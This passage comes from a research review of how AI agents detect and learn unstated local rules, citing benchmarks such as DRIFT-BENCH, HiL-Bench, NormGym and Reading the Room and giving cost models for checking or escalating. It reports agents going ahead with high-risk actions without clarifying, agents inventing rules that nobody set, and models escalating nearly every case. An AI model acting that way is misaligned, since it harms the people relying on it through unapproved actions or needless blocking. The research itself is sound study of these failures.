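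Asking can also make agents perform worse. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put faults such as missing details and false assumptions into instructions for agents that operate computers, databases and online services. The faults cut performance by about 40%, and agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases instead of clarifying first. Letting agents ask questions improved their results with computers and databases, whose state they could inspect, but worsened them with online services, whose workings they couldn't see. The researchers attribute the decline to the extra conversation the agents had to keep track of. Testers should therefore compare results with and without the option to ask.

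The wording of a question determines whether it can uncover a local rule. *DelegationBench* (2026) has 48 matched pairs of scenarios and distinguishes asking for permission from asking for missing information. It reports that a plain "yes" resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but was far less reliable when a question mixed the two kinds. Suppose the invoice agent asks its colleague, "Shall I pay this now?" The colleague, who has already told it to pay, says yes, and the agent pays on one approval without learning the firm's rule. Asking "How many signatures does a payment need?" would have checked for the rule. A tester who counts every question as a check would give the agent credit for either question.

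### When a policy has several readings

A rule in the agent's context can still leave a gap, which the agent may fill without comment. Amazon, for example, accepts returns of most products in "original or unused condition", but its policy doesn't specify whether a jacket someone has tried on qualifies. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) used this policy to write 40 return requests that each had more than one defensible outcome. They combined each request with ten simulated customers and gave the resulting 400 scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

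The four models all reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. If each model had picked at random from the overall mix of outcomes, all four would have matched about 1.5% of the time, so they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

Some of this disagreement is inconsistency within each model. When the researchers ran the same scenarios three times, two runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Part of the variation comes from the simulated customers, whose messages differed from run to run. Still, a model that gives a different ruling each time probably has no settled default norm, so such cases wouldn't suit a test of whether it recognizes departures from one.

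The agents could pass a case to a human, and did so in 16% of the conversations. Every case was ambiguous, so this roughly shows how often they treated the ambiguity as something for a person to decide. It isn't a recall score, because granting the refund was often just as defensible. Two human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible in the ten requests they reviewed.

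Clearer rules helped somewhat. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a definite rule for each ambiguity, and the average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. A company that wants consistent decisions should therefore both clarify its policy and teach its agent to ask.

### Gaps that a default norm hides

HiL-Bench excludes most hidden departures from general norms by design. Trinh and colleagues told annotators to reject any gap that a common engineering default could fill, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer could guess it. A missing value had to come from a very large range, which would rule out the number of signatures on a payment, since one, two and three are the only likely answers. Annotators also had to reject business definitions that obviously contradict common sense and requirements that no reasonable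 engineer would think of. These criteria make the test fair, because an agent can't pass by luck and isn't tested on absurd gaps. But they also exclude many of the rules for which an agent is most likely to apply a default without asking.

LHAW excludes hidden departures at a later stage. Pu and colleagues remove a piece of information from a task and run agents on what remains. If the shortened version is a valid but different task, they discard it. For example, removing the last four words from "pay the invoices that have two signatures" leaves a valid instruction to pay all the invoices. An agent that saw only the short version would find nothing missing, like an agent that nobody has told about the two-signature rule.

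Even among visible gaps, agents seem to miss the less obvious ones more often. Tao and colleagues found that models often detected false statements in a question more easily than rankings with no stated criterion or descriptions that fit several things. A false statement conflicts with what the agent finds on the web, whereas an agent given no criterion can choose a plausible one and carry on without meeting a contradiction.

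A vague word is closer to a hidden departure than a missing value is, because the sentence around it still looks complete. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three versions of each of 750 programming problems, one omitting the goal, one omitting technical requirements and one replacing a precise term with a vague one. The best of the eleven agents, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing requirements through conversation, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Li, Wu and Chang still report that agents struggled significantly with ambiguous terminology. A contract that redefines "Trademarks" should be even harder, since the word has a clear ordinary meaning.

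The difference between programming and database tasks in HiL-Bench offers weaker support. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models assume answers in programming tasks because they have strong expectations about how software usually works, whereas an undefined business term in a database task looks more obviously incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit this explanation because their recall was much lower on programming tasks. However, four of the ten models in the paper's appendix, including all three from OpenAI, had higher recall on programming than on database tasks, so strong expectations can't be the whole explanation.

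The exclusions in HiL-Bench and LHAW, along with the earlier results on documentation searches and redefined words, make it likely that scores for asking overstate how often agents would recognize a departure. The size of the overstatement is unknown.

HiL-Bench could be harder than real work because its simulated colleague refuses very broad questions. An agent that suspects a local rule without knowing what it is may have nothing more specific to ask. A real finance manager could easily answer "Do you have any special rules for approving payments?" and mention the second signature.

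In these studies, no agent that faced a changed local rule could ask a person who knew it. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their agents could consult only documentation. A tester could adapt a HiL-Bench task to cover this case. Suppose a user asks how many orders a company shipped last week, and the company's weeks run from Saturday to Friday. The database doesn't mention this, but a simulated colleague knows it. A query that starts the week on Monday would run without an error and return a believable number. For comparison, the tester could ask how many "large orders" the company shipped, with no definition of "large" in the database. If an agent asked about large orders 80% of the time but about the week only 10% of the time, the difference would show how much its default norm kept it from noticing that information was missing. The test would also need a matched company whose weeks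 do start on Monday.

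## Whether agents learn a community's unwritten rules

Asking about a rule works when somebody is able and willing to state it. But communities also enforce rules that none of their members has put into words. A new employee who posts long messages in a team's chat channel may get no replies, and may realize only gradually that the team expects a line or two. The silence is a *sanction*, a community's visible response to a breach of its norm. Other sanctions include penalties, complaints and refusals to cooperate. An agent that can't look up a rule or ask about it may still be able to infer it from what the community sanctions.

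Two studies already mentioned, NormGym and *Reading the Room*, test whether agents can learn unwritten rules. In both, an agent joins a community and can discover the rule only by watching, acting and seeing what happens.

### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both studies, and her colleagues call the underlying ability *normative competence*. In Li and colleagues' summary, a normatively competent agent detects sanctions, attributes them to the behavior that caused them, and adjusts both its own compliance and what it sanctions in others. Neither study tests agents on sanctioning others.

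Suppose the invoice agent releases the €900 on one approval, and the finance manager reverses the payment without explanation. The agent first has to recognize that the reversal is an objection and not a bank error. It then has to work out what she objected to, which could be the number of approvals, the amount, the supplier or the day of the week. If it concludes that the day was the problem, it will pay the next invoice on one approval on a different day, and she will reverse that payment too.

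Wynn and colleagues argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, requires agents that can learn a community's unwritten rules. The usual methods train a model toward a fixed target, such as the preferences of human raters or a list of written principles. A fixed target can't account for norms that differ between communities and change quickly. Many norms are also arbitrary, so an agent can't derive them by reasoning about what would benefit people. Communities classify almost every behavior as acceptable or not, so a complete list of norms is impractical.

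The argument is most convincing for communities whose members can't or won't explain their rules, where an agent may have only normative competence to rely on. When an agent can check, normative competence is a poor substitute, because someone has to break a rule before anyone can learn from the punishment. At a firm, asking the finance manager takes a minute, whereas a sanction usually comes after the money has left the account.

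### Why the tests use silly rules

An agent can pass a test of a familiar convention, such as joining the back of a line, by recalling its pretraining. Earlier tests of social behavior had this limitation. CASA, a 2024 benchmark, put web agents in online shops and discussion forums and found that they rarely noticed conflicts with cultural norms and often violated them. Those agents are now obsolete, and a model could have read about the norms tested. Li and colleagues point out that later benchmarks also rely on recognizable conventions, including NormAct (2026), which leaves a relevant social norm unstated in a physical task. NormGym and *Reading the Room* instead tested norms that models couldn't have known in advance, and found that current models have trouble learning them.

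Both studies use *silly rules*, which a community enforces even though they don't affect anyone's welfare. Real communities have many of them, including dress codes and greeting rituals. In NormGym, one community forbids moving on every third turn. In *Reading the Room*, another requires every message to begin with the invented word "gramblix". An agent that follows such a rule has almost certainly learned it from the community.

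Silly rules may be harder to infer than most rules at a firm, such as the two-signature rule, whose obvious purpose could help an agent guess it. But many silly rules don't contradict a default norm. An agent that adds a dagger symbol to a message, for instance, doesn't have to change anything else it would have written. Success with such a rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent would give up a familiar convention.

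### How an ideal learner would use other people's behavior

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, describe how a newcomer could infer norms by Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. The newcomer assumes that most members follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It then compares possible sets of norms by how well they explain what everyone has done:

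$$P(N \mid h) \propto P(N) \times P(h \mid N)$$

*N* is a possible set of norms, and *h* is the history of everyone's behavior. *P(N)* is the probability the newcomer assigned to those norms before watching, and *P(h | N)* is the probability of that behavior if the norms were in force. In the simulated world, agents gather apples from land divided into territories. An agent that passes up apples on someone else's land is acting against its own interest, which suggests that a norm forbids taking them.

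This reasoning can also rule out a wrong hypothesis. Suppose that at another invented firm, only payments to new suppliers need two signatures. The agent pays a new supplier on one approval, and the finance manager reverses the payment. The agent now considers a broad rule that every payment needs two signatures and a narrow rule that only payments to new suppliers do. Both explain the reversal, and the agent gives the broad rule an 80% chance.

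It then watches colleagues pay established suppliers on one approval, and nobody objects. Suppose that if the broad rule were in force, someone would object to half of these payments. Under the narrow rule, nobody would object to any of them. Each payment without an objection therefore halves the odds in favor of the broad rule, which start at 4 to 1. After *n* such payments, the odds are

$$4 \times 0.5^n$$

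| Payments without an objection | Probability of the broad rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

The agent can discard the broad rule without making another mistake or asking anyone. It would discard it even sooner if it also considered that colleagues would rarely make a payment with only one approval if the firm forbade it.

How quickly an agent learns which rule applies depends on how reliably the firm enforces its rules. If colleagues object to half of all breaches, the probability of the broad rule falls below 5% after seven payments without an objection. If they noticed and objected to only one breach in 20, it would take 85 such payments. A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence against the broad rule in an office where nobody sees what others pay.

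Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their learners needed far less experience than agents that acquire habits from sanctions by trial and error. But their learners began with a defined set of possible rules, whereas a language model has to generate the right rule before it can compare it with the alternatives.

### How NormGym works

NormGym is set on a grid that represents a public place, such as a café, a bank or a library. Six to ten agents move around it, and each agent's shirt color shows which of three social groups it belongs to. A language model controls the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

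Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms of four types. Twelve restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Eleven restrict how or when they may move. Sixteen prescribe the shape of the line at the counter, and eleven allocate shared resources, such as by giving each social group its own seats. Any agent can physically break a norm, but a red X then appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

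The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At every step it chooses a move, writes down its best guess at the norm and says how confident it is. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer may see another agent punished. The newcomer then uses its last guess, which it can no longer revise, in new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place.

The researchers arranged these episodes so that the shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. Avoiding violations is not enough, because an agent can do that by standing still, just as an invoice agent can obey the two-signature rule by never paying anyone. The researchers also trained small neural networks from scratch on each norm. With penalties, one type of network waited on more than half of its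 steps and completed only 10.7% of its goals in the café. Without penalties, it completed all of them.

### What NormGym found

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in unfamiliar places | Goals completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
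| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always reached its goals but broke the norm along the way in many episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when told the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. The researchers ran this control only for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how many of Claude's violations have the same cause.

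The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it appears in the table. Each model learned each norm only once, and all the test episodes for a norm used the same final guess. The scores therefore rest on 50 learning attempts, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the 11-point difference. The order also varied with the type of norm. Claude succeeded in 66.7% of café episodes about lines at the counter, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.8%. For norms about shared resources, GPT-5.6 Sol led 48.5% to 30.3%. A tester who used only one type of norm could easily pick the wrong model for a community with rules of another type.

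Li and colleagues also report a human score of 88%, which isn't an average. They recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms from a random set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. They then kept only the best result for each norm. If a typical person had a 40% chance of learning a norm, the chance that at least one of four people would learn it is

$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 87\%$$

Typical people could therefore do worse than Claude Opus 5, even with a human score of 88%. The researchers say they wanted to verify that people could solve the tasks, not to estimate average human ability. The score is enough to verify that, but not to conclude that people are better at this than models.

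NormGym measures whether an agent can learn a local norm more than whether it recognizes that one exists, because the prompt tells the newcomer to infer the norm the group is following. An agent at a firm seldom gets that hint.

### Learning from mistakes more than from watching

The newcomers' guesses about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others act without punishment. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then leveled off short of the right answer, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized.

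In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this conclusion, and none received a red X. The model revised its conclusion only when it received a penalty itself.

An ideal learner would have dropped its belief after just one of those moves if the community punished every violation, as it does in NormGym. The prompt explains what a red X means but doesn't say that every violation gets one, so an agent could reasonably have doubted that. But even if the learner began with 80% confidence in its belief and thought that the community punished only one violation in ten, the odds in favor of the belief after 173 unpunished moves would be 4 × 0.9<sup>173</sup>, or about 1 in 20 million.

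The design of the agent's memory may explain part of this weakness. The newcomer receives a record of its last ten steps, which lists everyone's positions but marks only its own violations. The prompt also tells it in words when it has been penalized, while another agent's penalty appears only in the image. After that step, the newcomer can remember the other agent's penalty only if its own reasoning mentioned it. A tester could measure how much this matters by adding everyone's penalties to the record and running the test again. If the model then learned from others, the weakness could be fixed by improving the record, without changing the model.

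Whatever the cause, an agent that learns this way is disruptive as a newcomer because it learns nearly every rule by breaking it. The invoice agent could see a year of colleagues' payments and still learn about the second signature only when someone reversed one of its own payments.

The models also tended to infer rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol divide each final guess into separate rules and compare them with the real norm. It classified 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as invented and another 29% as mere restatements of the instructions. For a norm about the shape of a line, Claude described the line correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Such additions often do no harm in NormGym, where a newcomer can take a detour and still succeed. But at a firm, an agent that wrongly inferred that payments go out only on Fridays might delay an urgent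 one.

### Fine-tuning a small model

Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained one version to pick the right norm from a list, another to choose a permitted move, a third to judge whether someone else's move broke the norm, and a fourth both to choose moves and to judge them.

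All the trained versions got better at what they practiced. Accuracy at judging other agents' moves, for example, rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But little of this improvement carried over to the full test, which had three café episodes for each of 17 norms. The untrained model never succeeded. The version trained on both choosing and judging did best, succeeding in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%), and none of the others exceeded 3.9%.

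Even the best version hardly changed its guesses after seeing what happened to others, so the training didn't correct the main weakness of the larger models. The test norms also came from the same four types as the training norms. For example, a model trained on rules about the left door was tested on a rule about the right door. It would probably do no better with an entirely new kind of rule. Still, the experiment trained only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might gain more from the same training.

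### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues have three agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions, revising their answers over three rounds after reading one another's reasoning. Two agents, both running on GPT-5-nano, know a hidden norm about how to write messages. The third, the newcomer, runs on the small open model Gemma-3 4B. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

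Some of the 48 norms require a symbol, an emoji or a certain number of paragraphs, while others require an invented word, such as "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer goes through 50 questions, at first mostly watching the others debate and later mostly taking part.

The researchers first gave the newcomer a memory of its last ten debates and nothing else. It almost never followed the norm, even when they replaced the small model with a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They then added a *normative module*, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message to fit the community's norm before sending it. They built four kinds:

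- *Direct Edit* receives transcripts of earlier debates and rewrites the message to match how the others write.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to follow that description.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that followed the norm with messages that the community refused to answer, and looks for the difference.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the norm to be and what each of the other agents seems to believe.

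The modules helped considerably. Direct Edit was the most reliable, with 61% of messages following the norm on average. Averaged over the four kinds, modules running on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, about twice as often as those running on GPT-5-nano or Qwen3 8B. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma but only 12% with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen, probably because a module that describes the norm wrongly then edits every message to fit that description.

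More elaborate reasoning about other agents did little to improve norm-following. In a smaller comparison on six norms, using only Qwen3 8B, a newcomer with the Theory of Mind module followed the norm 20.0% of the time. Having it also consider what the others thought of it raised the figure to 21.1% but required 40% more model calls per update.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need a dedicated mechanism for learning norms, but the modules may do better largely because their prompts say what to look for. The prompts for three of the modules say that the community has hidden criteria or a hidden norm, and the prompt for Direct Edit says to match the others' style. The prompt for the newcomer with only a memory doesn't mention a norm. It says to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others are unwilling to engage.

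This makes the memory-only newcomer the closest thing in either study to a test of recognition. It repeatedly received "No response." and had examples of accepted messages, but it didn't work out that its own way of writing was the problem. A tester could find out whether it failed to suspect a rule or lacked the skill to infer one by adding a sentence to its prompt saying that the community has an unstated rule about messages. If its score then approached those of the modules, it had failed to suspect a rule.

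Some norms were much harder to follow than others, and not always because the newcomer failed to identify them. The average success rate was 61% for norms that required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase, but 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. A model can know that it should use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Replacing a common word with an invented one was also harder than adding an invented word in a fixed place (30% success against about 45%). The researchers point out that a substitution has to continue throughout the message. Substitution may also be harder because it alone requires the model to avoid a word it would normally write.

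A few differences had no obvious explanation. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time under an otherwise identical norm. Testers therefore need many norms of each kind, because the result for a single norm may depend on its wording.

### Whether agents copy irrelevant habits

A newcomer that imitates everything will follow the community's norm without knowing which behavior is the norm. To detect such imitation, both studies gave community members habits that nobody enforced, but they reached different conclusions.

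Wynn and colleagues found widespread copying of individual members' habits that were not norms. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, while individual members habitually used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module treated all four as required in every message. In general, the modules that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits, though those that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less.

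The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The modules apparently didn't copy less, and both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply, each by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Some of that drop may have occurred because a required symbol is harder to spot in a message that begins with a sonnet.

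Li and colleagues found much less copying. They chose eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one of those cases, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of rules about lining up and giving way.

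The two experiments differ in several respects that could account for this:

| | Li and colleagues | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B |
| Sanction | A red X on the offender right after the move | "No response." to a whole message |
| Who receives sanctions | Any agent that breaks the norm | Only the newcomer |
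| Irrelevant habits | A different kind of behavior from the norm | Taken from the same list as the norms |
| Norms tested | Eight that the model had already mastered | Not limited to norms a model had mastered |
| What counts against the agent | Breaking the norm or missing a goal | Copying any irrelevant habit |

The sanctions are probably an important part of the explanation. A red X identifies the move that caused it, whereas "No response." could be a reaction to anything in a message of up to 200 words. A newcomer can't tell from it whether the message lacked the lightning bolt, the star or "velmish", so including all of them is a sensible way to get an answer, at least until copying has a serious downside.

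The norms and habits chosen for NormGym also made copying less likely. A model that has already learned a norm perfectly is the least likely to confuse it with something else. Pausing after every move also does not resemble a rule about doors, while a star and a lightning bolt are equally plausible as the required symbol.

The experiments also score copying differently. If GPT-5.6 Sol had copied the pauses but still reached its goals without a violation, the episode would have counted as a success, while the same behavior in the debate would have counted as copying. The Direct Edit module had instructions to match the patterns in the transcripts, so it was following them when it copied a habit. Copying by the Contrastive module is better evidence of a failure, because its instructions were to find the simplest rule that would explain the refusals.

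The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. GPT-5.6 Sol can often ignore an irrelevant habit when sanctions are clear and the habit doesn't resemble the norm, but Claude Opus 5 invented many rules, which suggests that strong models also read too much into what they see. Neither study shows how a strong model would do with vague sanctions and habits that look like rules, the situation a newcomer at a firm is most likely to face. A tester could find out by putting GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate with the same habits, first with "No response." and then with a reply that marks the offending part of the message.

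## When checking a rule is worth its cost

Few organizations would pay for an agent to check every task, so the agent has to decide which checks are worth their cost.

### The decision rule

The comparison depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the case is a departure.
- *L* is the loss if the agent makes a silent default in a departure.
- *s* is the chance that a check finds the local rule and the agent then applies it.
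- *c* is the cost of the check.

An agent that doesn't check has an expected loss of *pL*. An agent that checks always pays *c*, and it still suffers the loss in departures where the check fails. It should check if

$$c + p(1-s)L < pL, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \times s \times L > c$$

The left side of the second inequality is the expected saving from a check. Suppose the agent at the two-signature firm has opened the payment form and found only one signature line. In the earlier example, this left about a 5% chance that the firm requires two signatures. Asking the finance manager takes five minutes of her time, worth €4, and leads the agent to the right action 90% of the time. The loss is the average cost of the breach, which includes the work of reversing a payment and the occasional fraud that a second signatory would have caught. It is less than the full €900 because most invoices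 that go out on one approval are genuine.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | Expected saving | Check for €4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment, serious breach | 0.05 | €200 | €9.00 | Yes |
| One payment, minor breach | 0.05 | €50 | €2.25 | No |
| Minor breach, with a cue | 0.24 | €50 | €10.80 | Yes |
| Minor breach, ten payments | 0.05 | €50 each | €22.50 | Yes, before the first |

The cue in the third row could be a ledger with two names beside every payment. If such ledgers are six times as common at firms with the rule as at similar firms without it, seeing one raises the probability of a departure from 5% (odds of 1:19) to 24% (odds of 6:19).

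The fourth row has no cue, but the agent can apply one answer to all ten payments. Two payments would be enough to justify the check. This assumes that the agent remembers the answer and that the firm doesn't change its rule. If the rule had a 0.5% chance of changing before each payment, the remembered answer would have about a 5% chance of being out of date after ten payments. An agent with ten more payments to make should then check again, but the agents Xu and colleagues tested seldom did.

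The value of *s* can be much lower than 90%. For instance, Wu and Xiao's searches of contracts usually missed the needed definition. If *s* were 35%, a check would save €3.50 of the expected €10 loss in the first row, so it would be worth doing only if it cost less than that, as an automatic search usually does.

Checking can also introduce errors, as definitions sometimes did in answers to Wu and Xiao's contract questions. Suppose that in 2% of ordinary cases the agent misreads the policy and holds up a valid payment, at a cost of €50. Ordinary cases are 95% of the total, so these mistakes add 0.95 × 0.02 × €50, or €0.95, to the average cost of a check. That wouldn't change any decision in the table, but it could if misreadings were common.

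### Estimating the chance of a departure

*p* is the hardest number to obtain. An agent's own doubt can help it estimate *p* only if doubt is more common in departures than in ordinary cases. The ledger raised *p* because it was six times as common at firms with the rule as at firms without it. If an agent is equally confident in both kinds of case, the corresponding ratio is 1, and its reported confidence leaves *p* at 5%. Wu and Xiao's results for redefined words were close to this.

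An agent that relied on its confidence could easily make the wrong choice. If it were 98% sure that one approval was enough, it would set *p* at 2% and calculate that checking would save an expected €3.60 on the serious breach. It would then pay without checking, although the true chance is 5%, which is high enough to justify a check. Its confidence probably reflects how common the one-approval rule is in general, which it has already counted in the 5%.

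The estimated chance that a local rule departs from the general norm therefore has to come from cues, the kind of rule, and the record of past departures. Approval limits, for example, differ a great deal between companies, but the way to add up an invoice doesn't. If the team running the agent has checked the approval rules of 40 clients and found departures at 6, 15% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next client.

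The record will be biased if it contains only cases the agent chose to check. An agent that checks only suspicious ledgers will mostly record suspicious firms and so overestimate *p* for the rest, while one that never checks will record no departures at all. A few random checks would correct both errors. Checking one ordinary-looking payment in 20 would cost an average of €0.20 per payment.

### How readily models hand over a decision

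Models already behave as if they had some trade-off between errors and interruptions, and it varies widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured it for eight models that could either act on a prediction or hand the decision to a person, which they call *escalating*. Their cost model is the same as the rule above with *s* = 1, because they treat the person's decision as correct by definition. If escalating costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

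$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

The main tasks came from four large datasets of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

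DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model an accuracy figure to separate its attitude to risk from its beliefs about its own accuracy. In a loan prompt, for example, they might tell it that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below is calculated from the formula and shows how costly an error would have to be, relative to an escalation, for that threshold to be right.

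| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 escalations |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite number |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite number |

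The two GPT-5 models differ by 38 percentage points and the two Qwen models by 25. Size doesn't predict which model will be more cautious, since the larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one but GPT-5-mini escalated less than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts for this part of the study didn't mention costs. But a company that replaced one model with another from the same family could unknowingly change how often its agent asks for help. If the thresholds carried over to the invoice, where the agent has a 95% chance of being right, six of the eight models would tend to pay and the other two would tend to ask. Unless someone told them the cost of the breach, they would do the same whether it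 was €50 or €200. The thresholds are only rough summaries, though, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate from the escalation rate. If a model escalated as often without a figure as it had when told 90%, they took its estimate to be 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

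A model's average estimate of its accuracy can be nearly right even when its estimates for particular tasks are far off. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on Wikipedia comments. Overconfident models also didn't always have low thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated most cases. A tester therefore has to measure a model's threshold and confidence separately, and should use the kind of task the model will handle at work.

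A fifth set of tasks asked which group of people a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of these cases, and the accuracy figure made little difference. Models can apparently treat a whole kind of decision as one for a person to make, though they probably don't treat routine invoices that way.

### Stating the costs and training on the arithmetic

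The same study tested whether models would make better decisions if they were told how much worse a wrong action was than escalating. Some prompts stated that it was four times as bad, which made a 75% chance of being right the correct threshold for acting. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
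| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only when it was told the costs and also reasoned at length. When it reasoned at length without knowing the costs, its predictions got better but it also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change separately, perhaps because even its lowest reasoning setting includes a little reasoning. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios each, compared with 250 for the others, so small differences between them mean little.

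DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every set of tasks, including the film ratings, which they had left out of training. It also handled different wordings and errors that cost from 2 to 50 times as much as an escalation.

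Without the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans, but this overstates its ability, because when an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same decision. When an error cost four times as much, the exact accuracy mattered, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

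The main limitation of the training for local rules is that it taught the model to apply a decision rule when it already had the probability, but an agent at a new firm has to estimate the probability itself. A company could supply an estimate from its own records, such as "6 of our last 40 clients had unusual approval rules". A tester could vary that number to find when an agent begins to check, then remove it and see whether the agent still checks.

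Escalating also differs from checking a rule. A finance manager who takes over the invoice will handle it correctly, but unless she explains why she held it, the agent learns nothing it can use on the next invoice. The study offered escalation as one of two options in every case, so it can't show whether an agent would think of escalating unprompted.

### Waiting before deciding

An agent can often best decide whether to check a rule just before the payment goes out, rather than at the start of the task, because cues may turn up during the work.

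*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes mathematically when a small model should keep writing its answer and when it should hand the task to a stronger model. As the small model writes, it updates an estimate of its chance of success. In a simulation, a rule that ignored the value of future evidence handed off 68% of tasks, and 93.4% of answers were correct. A rule that accounted for that value handed off 40%, and 96.0% of answers were correct, at a lower cost.

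These results come from a simulated world in which the theory's assumptions hold by design. When Shaikh violated those assumptions by having 30% of the small model's failures give the same signals as its successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks passed on also fell, even though the model needed more help. A silent default is this kind of failure, because the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong.

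The only test with real models used one pair of Qwen coding models on 257 programming tasks, with a simpler rule than the one in the simulation. The stronger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. The stronger model would be much less useful for the invoice, since it wouldn't have had access to the firm's payments policy either.

### Asking, looking up or flagging

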